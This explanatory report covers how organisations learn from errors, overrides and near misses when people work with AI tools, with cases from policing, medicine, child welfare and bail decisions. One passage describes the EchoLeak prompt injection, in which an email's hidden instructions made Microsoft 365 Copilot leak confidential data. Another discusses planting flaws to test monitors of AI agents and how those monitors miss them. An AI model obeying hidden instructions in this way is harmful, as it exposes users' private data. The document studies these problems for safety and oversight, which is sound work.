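# How organisations learn from the errors, overrides and near misses of people working with AI

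## What does it mean for an organisation to learn from people and AI working together?

Organisational learning is the process by which a firm, hospital or public agency finds out what goes wrong in its work and changes how it does that work. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982), Chris Argyris, a Harvard scholar of organisations, wrote that an organisation learns to the extent that it finds and corrects its errors. He added the harder condition that it must also be able to tell when it cannot find or correct them.

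Much of this work now involves AI systems that recommend, draft or check while people decide. Michigan's health department uses an AI tool to review food-assistance cases before payments go out. In March 2026, an official told state senators that the department had reviewed 17,500 cases this way in three months, and that in about 1,500 case reads the tool had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). These figures don't show how many errors the tool missed or how many correct payments it flagged by mistake. A lawyer at the ACLU of Michigan, a civil rights organisation, has asked what evidence the department has that the tool works. Testing the software alone would not answer that question, because what happens to a family also depends on what staff do when the tool flags a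 case.

### The day after a correction

In late 2025 the police department of Heber City, Utah, tested Draft One, Axon's software for drafting police reports from body-camera audio. The police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council about a report from another department with similar software, which said that the officer had turned into a frog and a magic book had begun granting wishes. A *Harry Potter* film had been playing in the background, according to Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025). Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) places much the same story in Heber City itself, with a Disney film.

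Signed reports in Heber City go to a supervisor and then to the records staff, who often send them back, according to Sever. Suppose a records clerk notices the sentence about the frog and returns the report, and the officer deletes the sentence. The file is now correct, but the department may not have learned anything from the error.

The clerk and the officer both know that the software can mistake a film for a real event. Anyone else would need a record to learn this, and in 2025 EFF, a digital-rights group, found that there was hardly any. The draft disappeared once the officer closed the window, and the logs showed little more than who had requested a draft and signed the disclosure. A police chief therefore could not count how often officers corrected drafts, or tell whether a false statement in a finished report came from the officer or the software. An Axon product manager said the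 design was meant to spare customers "disclosure headaches".

A California law, SB 524, now requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as the final report, according to a press release from the California Senate. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to AW Attorneys' *SB 524*, and Axon's *Draft One User Guide* now lists a retention report for original drafts. But an agency will learn from a stored draft only if somebody compares it with the final version, asks why the two differ and acts on the answer.

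### Errors, overrides and outcomes

A human-AI configuration is the whole arrangement in which people and an AI system do a job: the model, interface, roles, rules, workload and incentives. Two employers can run the same software in different configurations. The Summit County sheriff's office ran Draft One with a setting that plants obvious errors in every draft, which deputies had to find and remove before they could continue. The police department in nearby Heber City ran it without that setting, which its chief had not heard of. Summit County found that careful checking reduced the time savings, and stopped using the product.

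*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a tool that examines head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives the radiologist a probability score. An error is a step that a person or a machine carries out wrongly, as when the tool gives a low score to a scan with a visible bleed. An override is a person's decision to depart from what the AI recommended or was about to do, as when the radiologist reports a bleed despite the low score. An override can also be an error, because the radiologist may see a bleed where there is none.

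The outcome is what happened afterwards, such as whether the patient was in fact bleeding and how the patient fared. Agreement between the radiologist and the tool does not establish the outcome, because both can be wrong. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when the patient is about to go home because of a wrong score and a senior colleague spots the bleed in time. Luck can also produce a near miss. If the patient goes home and suffers brain damage, that is an incident, an event in which the AI system contributed to harm. Some definitions of an incident also include near misses, and public trackers use their own categories. The OECD's monitor, which lists the frog report as *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026), sorts events into incidents and hazards.

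### The feedback loop

An organisation learns from an error, override or near miss in five steps. People detect the event, record it and work out why it happened. The organisation then changes its procedure, and someone later checks whether the change helped. Different people often do different steps, and the process can fail at any of them.

Detection fails when people mistake a wrong output for a right one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Images explaining the advice did not significantly reduce this effect. The study used written cases rather than live patients, so it shows that biased advice can mislead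 clinicians but not how often this happens on a ward.

People can also notice a problem and leave no trace of it. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) reports on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals. The observations revealed 194 failures, most of them practical obstacles such as missing supplies or information. For 93% of the obstacles, the nurses did what they needed to continue the patient's care and told nobody. Even on a lenient count, only 7% of their responses alerted anyone to the problem. Nearly all of these hospitals had a reputation for excellent nursing, so carelessness is a poor explanation. The nurses were looking after the patient in front of them. No AI was involved, but a clerk who corrects an AI's mistake in one report and moves on to the next is doing the same thing.

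A record may also exist in a form that nobody can use. When processing delays led New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development to wrongly suspend some benefit payments, the ministry could not say how many people had lost money or for how long. That information was in individual client files, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits*.

Analysis goes wrong when people settle on the nearest cause. In the frog case, the software's reliance on sound, the vanished draft and the backlog of reports that made the officer hurry all need attention, even if the officer should also have read more carefully. The evidence is often not enough to separate such causes. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that reports of adverse events with AI medical devices rarely let an investigator separate the AI's contribution from that of the hardware, the data transfer, the workflow or the user.

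The fourth step, changing the procedure, needs authority that the people who found the problem may lack. An oncology nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that her daily troubles came from central supply and housekeeping, which were outside her unit. When a procedure does change, the change is often another prohibition. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) describes organisations that store each lesson as "do not do that again" or "add a guardrail", which adds guardrails without correcting the judgement that went wrong.

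Organisations can easily fail to check whether a change has worked, or check it with the wrong measure. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports on an Ada Lovelace Institute study based on interviews with 39 social workers at 17 British councils. The study found that assessments of AI transcription tools put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people. In an older example from Argyris, the senior managers of a large newspaper, whose dealings with each other were mostly win-or-lose contests, installed a new structure and a new financial information system. A year later, certain errors had gone but the more difficult ones were hidden inside the new system, so anyone who counted only visible errors would have judged the change a success.

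### Single-loop and double-loop learning

An organisation can complete all five steps without questioning what it is trying to do. Argyris and his collaborator Donald Schön distinguished two kinds of learning. In single-loop learning, people correct an action within the existing rules, while in double-loop learning they revise the rules and the assumptions behind them. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that turns the heat on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. In this comparison, double-loop learning would include examining whether 68 was the right setting.

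Li and Zhao give an example that can illustrate both single-loop and double-loop learning. A company has a policy that when a customer is upset, the AI assistant should show empathy before it discusses a solution. One customer wants to know the amount of a refund and gets angrier with each sympathetic sentence. A single-loop correction gives this customer the figure, and perhaps adds an instruction to express sympathy only once, but keeps the policy. Double-loop learning starts when the staff ask why they assumed that every upset customer wants comfort first. In Li and Zhao's analysis, the real mistake was misjudging what the customer needed, and a revised procedure would have the assistant find that out before choosing a reply, and pass the case to a person when it cannot.

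Single-loop learning is enough for most errors, and an office that reconsidered its basic aims after every typing mistake would get little done. It falls short when the rule itself causes the error. Argyris thought organisations were bad at noticing this, partly because questioning an objective tends to get someone into trouble, and partly because of how information travels. Front-line staff know concrete cases, while senior managers have to work from abstract totals that describe results but not how they came about. Staff who expect to be judged unfairly on those totals may withhold or doctor information. A monthly override rate is one such total, and nobody could work out from it that the assistant was comforting people who wanted a number.

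It is hard to say how common double-loop learning is around AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review that includes 22 papers on how people and AI systems learn from each other, concludes that most firms in the literature it covers reach single-loop learning at best, meaning they correct individual AI errors without redesigning the collaboration. The review also says that the organisational side of this learning has not been measured, so its conclusion is better read as an informed impression than as a survey result.

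The size of a fix does not determine which kind of learning took place. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report, from systemic oversight, in which someone retrains the system or changes the task, the staffing or the organisation. Even if a hospital retrained its model at great expense, that would still be single-loop learning if the target stayed the same.

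### Why the model is too small a unit

Whether an AI model's output does harm depends partly on the people working with it. Staff can catch a wrong output before it does any harm, but even correct outputs can do harm if they create more work than the staff can handle. Studying only the model and its mistakes would be simpler, but it would leave out these effects.

Suppose that each week a screening tool correctly identifies 80 patients who need a specialist, but the clinic has only 50 appointments. The queue grows by 30 people every week, even though the tool's accuracy score stays perfect. If the clinic sees patients in order of arrival, someone who joins at the start of the tenth week is behind 270 others and waits more than five weeks.

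False alarms put a similar load on staff. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a German car maker's chassis division that was introducing software to warn of impending machine failures. The early version followed rules that staff had drawn up from experience, and machine learning was planned for the next stage. It produced many false warnings, and an operator had to go and inspect the machine after each one. Operators coped by pooling the warnings and deciding which were urgent enough for a visit. That was sensible, but a true warning could be left waiting with the false ones.

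Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a five-stage pathway for following an event through all of this. The example here is a care-management program that ranks patients by need. The first two stages use examples from a real algorithm, and the rest continue hypothetically.

1. Upstream vulnerability: the developers use past medical spending as a stand-in for how ill people are.
2. AI behaviour: the software underestimates how ill Black patients are.
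3. Human-workflow mediation: a nurse accepts the score, questions it or has no time to look.
4. Decision or system effect: a patient who needed extra care does not get a place.
5. Downstream harm: the patient's illness gets worse.

Real events can skip stages, branch or stop partway. The clinic's overload becomes visible at the fourth stage, even though there was no inaccuracy at the second stage.

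Figures from Kenya show why the stages need separate counts. Reviewers examined 1,469 encounters at 16 primary-care clinics where clinicians used a language model for advice. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final clinical notes. They also found 118 encounters in which an existing risk had been fully mitigated. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the system. Neither the number of harmful recommendations nor the trial result would tell a clinic that more than half of the harmful advice had got past clinicians and into the notes, which is what it most needs to know to improve its checking.

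For each stage, Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose indicators, a responsible person and a response agreed in advance. If referrals exceed capacity, for instance, a hospital might adjust the tool's threshold, add appointments or withdraw the tool. Nobody has yet tested the scheme prospectively, and the paper uses literature chosen to illustrate its argument rather than found by systematic search. The scheme is more useful for deciding where to look for harm than for estimating how much there is.

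### Models, workers and procedures

Learning from AI at work can mean three different things, each of which can happen without the others. A model learns when developers train it on new data, and a worker learns from experience. An organisation learns when it changes its procedures, so that a newcomer who never saw the original error works differently because of it.

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) contains a proposal to train a clinical recommendation system on the occasions when clinicians override it. The retrained system would rank treatments differently. The clinic's protocols could stay exactly as they were, and unless someone told them, the clinicians would not know why the suggestions had changed. (The proposal also includes extra support, such as checklists, for clinicians who have trouble carrying out a recommendation.)

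Workers often learn without their organisation learning. One nurse in Tucker and Edmondson's study ran out of clean linen on a night shift, took some from another unit and brought back extra sets for her colleagues. She knew how to get round the shortage, but the hospital's linen supply was no better and the other unit now had less. In Heber City, Sergeant Rick Keel told a television station that the frog incident was when "we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports". If "we" means only the officers who heard the story, the department will gradually lose the lesson as they leave.

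Procedures can change while the model stays the same. In *Tuning the Stochastic Machine* (2026), an engineer describes an AI assistant that recommended a file-reading method because it was known to be fast. In this setup, the method could push work onto processor cores that the engineer wanted to keep free. The engineer corrected the code and added a dated rule to the assistant's standing instructions: never choose a mechanism by reputation, and state which memory, locks and cores it actually touches. The engineer reports no recurrence since, but gives no count of how often the same mistake could have arisen and does not present this one person's experience as a measure of the effect.

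Organisations learn through individuals who act on their behalf, as Argyris put it, so what one person knows has to reach the others. At the car plant, operators documented what they did about each warning. Colleagues could consult the notes when the next warning came, and the notes could also help train the planned machine-learning system. When a warning proved false, or a machine broke down without one, operators and specialists worked out why and adjusted the thresholds together. Management worried that these changes would become hard to trace, and considered letting only a few selected users make them.

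## What has to be recorded about each decision?

Notes like those at the car plant can help a colleague with the next case. To learn from many decisions at once, an organisation needs the same facts about each, including the ones that went well. The table uses invented entries to show a possible record of the radiologist's decision to report a bleed despite the AI tool's low score.

| Field | Example entry | Question that nobody can answer without it |
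|---|---|---|
| Input | Head scan and referral note as they stood at 14:05 | Did the AI have the information it needed? |
| AI output and version | Bleed score 0.12, version 3.2 | What did the AI get wrong, and does the current version still do it? |
| Judgement before seeing the output | Small bleed suspected | Did the AI change the person's mind? |
| Final decision | Bleed reported | Did the person follow the AI or override it? |
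| Reason | "Thin bright line along the skull" | What did the person see that the AI missed? |
| Time spent | 6 minutes | Was there time for a real check, and did the AI save any work? |
| Later outcome | Second scan confirmed the bleed | Who was right? |
| Count of all uses | 1,140 scans that month | How often does this happen? |

The last row describes the tool's use as a whole, so the hospital would count it once a month instead of entering it for every scan.

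Software can store the first two rows automatically. It has to keep the input as it was at the time, because staff may later add test results to a patient's file, and an investigator would then see information the AI never had. The version matters because AI products get updated. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of radiology AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which 44.9% had received software updates. A hospital that pools overrides from before and after an update cannot tell whether the update fixed a fault or introduced one.

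Recording a person's judgement before they see the AI's output makes it possible to tell whether the AI influenced them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and the researchers had planted errors in some of those ratings. The experts often disagreed with the wrong ratings, but they revised their own ratings only 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% of the time when it was right. The researchers could not have told from the final ratings alone whether an expert had kept their first rating or been persuaded by the AI.

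Asking for a first judgement takes time, and it is impossible when the AI's alert is what brings the case to someone's attention. Asking in a random sample of cases may be enough. Asking could also affect the decision. Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* that physicians using diagnostic software tend to stay with a diagnosis they have already made.

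Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend recording the person's reason for each decision in a free-text field. A menu is quicker to fill in and its answers are easier to count, but it can only offer reasons that its designer thought of. Either way, the entry is evidence of what the person was thinking, but it does not settle whether the person or the AI was right.

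The time people spend editing AI output is easy to overlook. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations, found few measurements of how long editing takes. In one comparison, the software needed about a minute to draft a note on a 15-minute appointment. In simulations, clinicians then took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A clinic that measured only the drafting time would overestimate the time saved.

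The outcome of a decision may appear months later in another department's files, so the record of the decision needs a case number that links it to the outcome. For some cases no outcome ever appears, which makes it harder to judge the AI and the person fairly.

Published studies often omit this information. Naye and colleagues searched for studies up to June 2025 that compared AI decision support in primary care with usual care or older software, and found 11. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. None reported when the model was developed, and only two had specified safety outcomes in advance.

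One of the 11 was a Norwegian trial with 44 physiotherapists, half of whom used a tool that recommended treatments based on similar past patients. After 12 weeks, patients whose physiotherapists used the tool had no less pain than the comparison group, which did better on physical function and ability to work. According to Naye and colleagues, the physiotherapists used the tool mainly to support their existing practice. But without a count of how often they agreed with its recommendations or overrode them, nobody can tell whether they ignored good advice or followed advice that did not help.

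### Errors per use

To calculate an error rate, an organisation must divide the number of errors by the number of uses, which is the denominator. Suppose that in a year staff report 40 errors in 20,000 uses of system A and 15 errors in 3,000 uses of system B. System A has more reported errors but a lower rate, at 2 per 1,000 uses compared with 5 for system B.

Dividing reported errors by the number of uses can give a misleading rate if staff leave errors unreported. Suppose staff report 40 errors in 20,000 uses of system A and 15 in 3,000 uses of system B. The reported rates are 2 and 5 per 1,000 uses, so system B looks worse. But if staff reported only one in ten of system A's errors and half of system B's, the true rates are 20 and 10 per 1,000, and system A is worse.

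Both problems affect the FDA's public database of medical device reports. The agency receives more than two million reports a year of suspected deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, according to its *MDR Data Files*. These reports alone cannot establish how often an event happens, partly because of under-reporting and a lack of information about how often people use each device, according to the agency's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*.

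Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses. Most of the others described hazards that could have caused harm in different circumstances. The analysts could not calculate how often using the devices led to harm, because they had no count of the scans and readings that went smoothly.

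The mix of reports also depends on who sends them. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266, and 184 concerned a single mammography device. That device may have been unusually faulty, or its manufacturer may have reported more diligently than others. Problems with how people used the devices made up 7% of the reports, but 56% of those involved harm, compared with 13% of the reports about faults in the devices. Part of this gap could be due to underreporting, if people tend to report these problems only after someone has been hurt.

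Newer counts have the same limits. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices and found 489 adverse events, all from 36 devices. The other 655 may be safe, or hospitals may hardly use them. A high count can mislead too. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a blood glucose monitor with 275 reports, 231 of them labelled "malfunction". Many of these 231 came from user error, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips.

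An organisation can do better with its own systems because its software can count every use, but it still has to choose the denominator that fits its question. In the Kenyan clinics, harmful advice reached the final notes in 4.6% of encounters (67 of 1,469), which measures how often patients are exposed to it. To judge how well clinicians check the advice, the clinics need the share of harmful recommendations that reached the notes, which is 58% (67 of 115).

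### What automated monitoring misses

A person or a program has to notice an error before anyone can count it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined how incidents were noticed at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. An incident here means a fault in the service, whether or not it harmed anyone. The study used a company database in which engineers record the cause of each incident, their discussions and the repair. It compared hundreds of thousands of resolved or mitigated incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

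People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, and automated monitors detected the rest. In the other services, people reported only 13.7%. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in the generative AI services, compared with 3.8% in the other services.

One monitor in the study raises an alert when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. If a language model returns a fluent but wrong answer, the call still counts as successful, so this kind of monitor raises no alert. Users often had to report bad answers. Many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service, and 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. Monitoring may well have improved since 2024.

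The 38.3% is a share of the incidents that people or monitors noticed. Incidents that both missed are not in the database, so the study cannot count them. It also covers only one company. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue more generally that developers and operators may be unable to detect harms spread thinly across many people, and must rely on reports from those affected.

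Reports from people were harder to deal with. Engineers had to pass 14.3% of them to a different team, compared with 9.3% of the incidents that monitors detected. Chen and colleagues explain that a monitor's alert names the affected service and often links to a repair guide. A "report a problem" button that automatically attached the input, output and version could give people's reports some of the same advantage.

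### Logs for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as searching the web, running code or making a purchase. It may take many steps between a person's instruction and the result, so an investigator needs more than a record of the final decision. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list three kinds of information that developers and operators should keep:

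- Activity logs contain everything that went into and came out of each part of the agent. This includes the instructions from the developer and the user, the web pages or emails that the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions, all with times.
- System documentation covers the exact version, its settings, its training and the changes in each update. In serious cases, investigators also need access to the same version so that they can rerun the event.
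- Tool information covers which tools the agent could use, what it tried to do with them and what errors occurred. For a shopping agent, it would include the contents of the basket before and after.

The categories help reveal different causes. An activity log can show that a web page contained a malicious instruction. A list of changes can point to an update that introduced a fault, and tool information can show that a website blocked the agent.

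Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem, but the public notices do not explain why the assistant complied. It may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own, or it may have distinguished between them and followed the hidden ones anyway. The email, the assistant's outputs and its written reasoning would help to decide between these explanations, although a model's written reasoning does not always match how it arrived at an action. Records of the defences before and after the fix would help investigators judge whether it was adequate.

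This list is mostly about the agent, but the people who work with it also make and catch errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes experiments in which a person worked with several AI agents, and the records show who introduced each error and who caught it. In three experiments, 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections were cases where the person caught an agent's error. The person often spotted problems that required scientific judgement, particularly by looking at plots, while the agents often found problems in code and logs. The agents also corrected the person. Once, when the person said the team had no data yet, the lead agent pointed to files already on the disk.

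### The costs of recording

Full logs contain people's messages, and sometimes their medical or financial details. Removing names reduces the risk, but others may still identify them. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping the complete logs for investigators for a limited time. Developers could extend that time when an investigation begins, or when an agent does riskier work such as helping with financial decisions. In 2025 Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under agreements with some customers, it normally stored nothing, which protects privacy but may leave an investigator with no logs to examine.

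A manager could use the time and override fields to rank radiologists by speed or by how often they disagree with the tool. Argyris observed that people withhold or doctor information when they expect to be judged unfairly. A radiologist who expects this could avoid attention by agreeing with the tool or by entering the same reason every time. To encourage honest entries, an organisation could keep them out of performance reviews, but it would have to convince staff that it was doing so.

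A caseworker who makes 60 decisions a day and takes a minute to record each one spends an hour a day on records. If software fills in everything it can, the caseworker may only have to write the reason. Asking for reasons only after overrides would save more time, but it would leave out every case in which the person and the AI made the same mistake. Also asking for reasons in a small random sample of agreements would cover some of these cases.

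Someone then has to read the records and respond to the alerts. A monitor with a lower threshold catches more problems but usually produces more false alarms, which take time from real incidents. Naye and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians overrode more than half of medication alerts, and note that clinicians become less likely to accept alerts as the alerts become more frequent. With AI agents, the gap between what an organisation can store and what its staff can read is even larger. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review.

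### Planting errors to test the checkers

Records of the errors people caught do not show how many they missed. When real errors are rare, an organisation can estimate the share people catch by planting errors among the cases they check. Suppose an AI system makes one serious error in every 1,000 cases, and a checker reviews 50 cases a day. The checker will meet a real error about once every 20 working days, so meeting 50 would take about 1,000 working days. Planting errors lets the organisation run the same test within weeks. If the checker finds 45 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%.

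Many airports test their security officers by projecting stored images of weapons onto X-ray images of real baggage. They do this because real bombs and guns hardly ever appear in passengers' bags, and people are more likely to miss things that they rarely see. The software records whether the officer responds and tells the officer the result. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport detected 88% of these images. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

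The 88% is a good guide to how often officers catch real weapons only if the test images look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 images, and estimated that 34% of the airport's test images looked artificially placed or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray, and 8% when it had used a bag. Officers may therefore have caught some of the test images because they recognised them as tests.

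Planted errors in AI outputs have a similar weakness, because the catch rate depends on how obvious the errors are. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors overall, with a rate of 29% for those two points away from the correct rating and 55% for those four points away. They also wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. An organisation needs this false rejection rate too, because a checker who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. The obvious errors that Summit County's software planted in police reports could show whether deputies were reading the drafts, but not whether they would notice a plausible mistake in a witness's account.

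Where the organisation plants the errors also matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes placing flaws, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, across all the work that AI agents do. The company would then measure the share that both its automated monitors and its human reviewers miss. Suppose the monitors pass 30% of the flaws to reviewers, who catch 90% of those. A test of the reviewers alone would show a 90% catch rate, although the company as a whole catches only 27%.

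Monitors can fail this kind of test completely. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes an experiment with 120 artificial sets of documents, 100 of which each contained one planted error. The sets with errors were statistically indistinguishable from the clean ones. The researchers could tell this only because they knew where the errors were.

A weapon planted in an airport scan exists only in the image, so missing it puts nobody in danger. A false dose planted in a live patient record could reach the patient. A hospital would therefore have to make the software reveal the error before anyone could act on it, or use copies of old cases. Copies are safer, but staff who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual.

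## What does it show when a person overrides the AI?

Software can count overrides automatically, which takes less effort than planting errors. The override rate is the share of the AI's recommendations that people do not follow. It counts good and bad overrides together, so a manager cannot conclude from a high rate alone that the AI is poor or the staff are stubborn, or from a low rate alone that the staff and the AI work well together.

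### Two offices with the same override rate

Two hypothetical offices use the same AI system for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to investigate an insurance claim. Each office receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and overrides 80. In Office A, 50 of the overrides correct a wrong recommendation and 30 reverse a right one. In Office B, only 10 correct a wrong recommendation and 70 reverse a right one.

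| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong recommendations that staff overrode | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right recommendations that staff overrode | 30 of 900 | 70 of 900 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff followed | 50 | 90 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 80 | 160 |

If the staff had followed the AI every time, each office would have made 100 errors. The staff in Office A made 20 fewer than that, and the staff in Office B made 60 more.

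The catch rate, meaning the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that people override, is 50% in Office A and 10% in Office B. An office also needs to know what share of its overrides were correct, which is 62.5% in Office A (50 of 80) and 12.5% in Office B (10 of 80). In a yes-or-no decision, each correct override removes an error and each incorrect one adds one, so overrides reduce the total number of errors only if more than half of them are correct. With more than two options, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, as when a doctor replaces one unsuitable drug with another.

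This arithmetic treats all errors as equally serious. If following a wrong recommendation did ten times as much harm as overriding a right one, Office B's 10 good overrides would have prevented more harm than its 70 bad ones caused.

A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret, because staff override less when the AI improves but also when they get tired of checking it. An overall rate can also hide that people override the AI more often for some groups than for others. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a risk assessment tool in Kentucky meant to help more defendants go home before trial. Judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities grew, and the total number of releases did not increase.

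An office cannot calculate a catch rate without knowing which recommendations were wrong, and a log of overrides does not show this. A software fault in a child-welfare agency gave researchers an unusual chance to identify the wrong recommendations.

### A fault in a child-welfare score

When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a tool that uses public records to estimate the risk to the children, on a scale from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". A worker could still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

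The tool sometimes displayed the wrong score because some of its database queries returned zeros in place of the real values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. If workers had followed the tool blindly, they would have treated all cases with the same displayed score alike.

Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. Of all cases labelled mandatory, they sent 66% for investigation, but only 57% of those given that label by mistake. Workers were less consistent in correcting scores that were too high, and the difference was clear only among the highest scores.

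Some evidence suggests that the workers were responding to real problems in the families. Among investigated cases in the 11-to-15 range, the county went on to provide services in more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

This early result has several limits. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions, so they could not test why workers departed from the scores. They counted a score as wrong if it differed from the recalculated score, which may itself be wrong about the child. The recalculated score could also include facts that came out later, such as a change in who was suspected of the abuse. The 57% does not mean that workers caught 43% of the errors, since some of the children with a wrong label may have needed an investigation anyway. Most of the displayed scores were also right or nearly right, so the study is weaker evidence of how workers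 would cope with a badly broken tool.

The workers had advantages that others may lack. They heard the call themselves, could look up the correct records in a separate system, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with the tool already in place would do as well.

The workers' good decisions did not repair the faulty queries. The tool displayed only a score. If it had also displayed the information behind the score, workers might have noticed the false zeros and reported them. But they might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records, which would have made them worse at catching errors.

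### Judges who depart from risk scores

Research on American bail judges is less favourable to overrides. In a large mid-Atlantic city, an algorithm scores each defendant on the risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. It recommends detention for about 16% of defendants and release for the rest, but the judge decides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

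A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient or stricter than its designers, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. Only the disagreement about risk shows whether she predicts better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues isolated that disagreement by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or get arrested. If only 11 of the 80 defendants the algorithm rated lowest risk would have missed court or been arrested after release, the judge made worse choices than the algorithm would have made.

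Some of those 80 low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Angelova and colleagues got round it by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released many more of them than others did. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge had released. They extended the trend to the point where a judge would release everyone in the group, which gave an estimated misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people in jail. They repeated the calculation for different scores to match the judges' different release rates.

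An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, although this figure is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. Consistent with this, the defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants.

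The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded risk factors. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted more to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

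A court could not easily use this method to grade its judges, because most of the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. Angelova and colleagues therefore report shares of the whole group. The differences between judges are not just luck, however, because a judge's results in the first half of the period helped to predict that judge's results in the second half.

The method also needs a clear standard of success. Bail judges in this city have one, because the law tells them to consider only the risk of misconduct. A call worker in Allegheny County may have good reasons to override a risk score that are unrelated to its accuracy, such as a recent investigation of the same family, and it would be unfair to count that override as a failed prediction.

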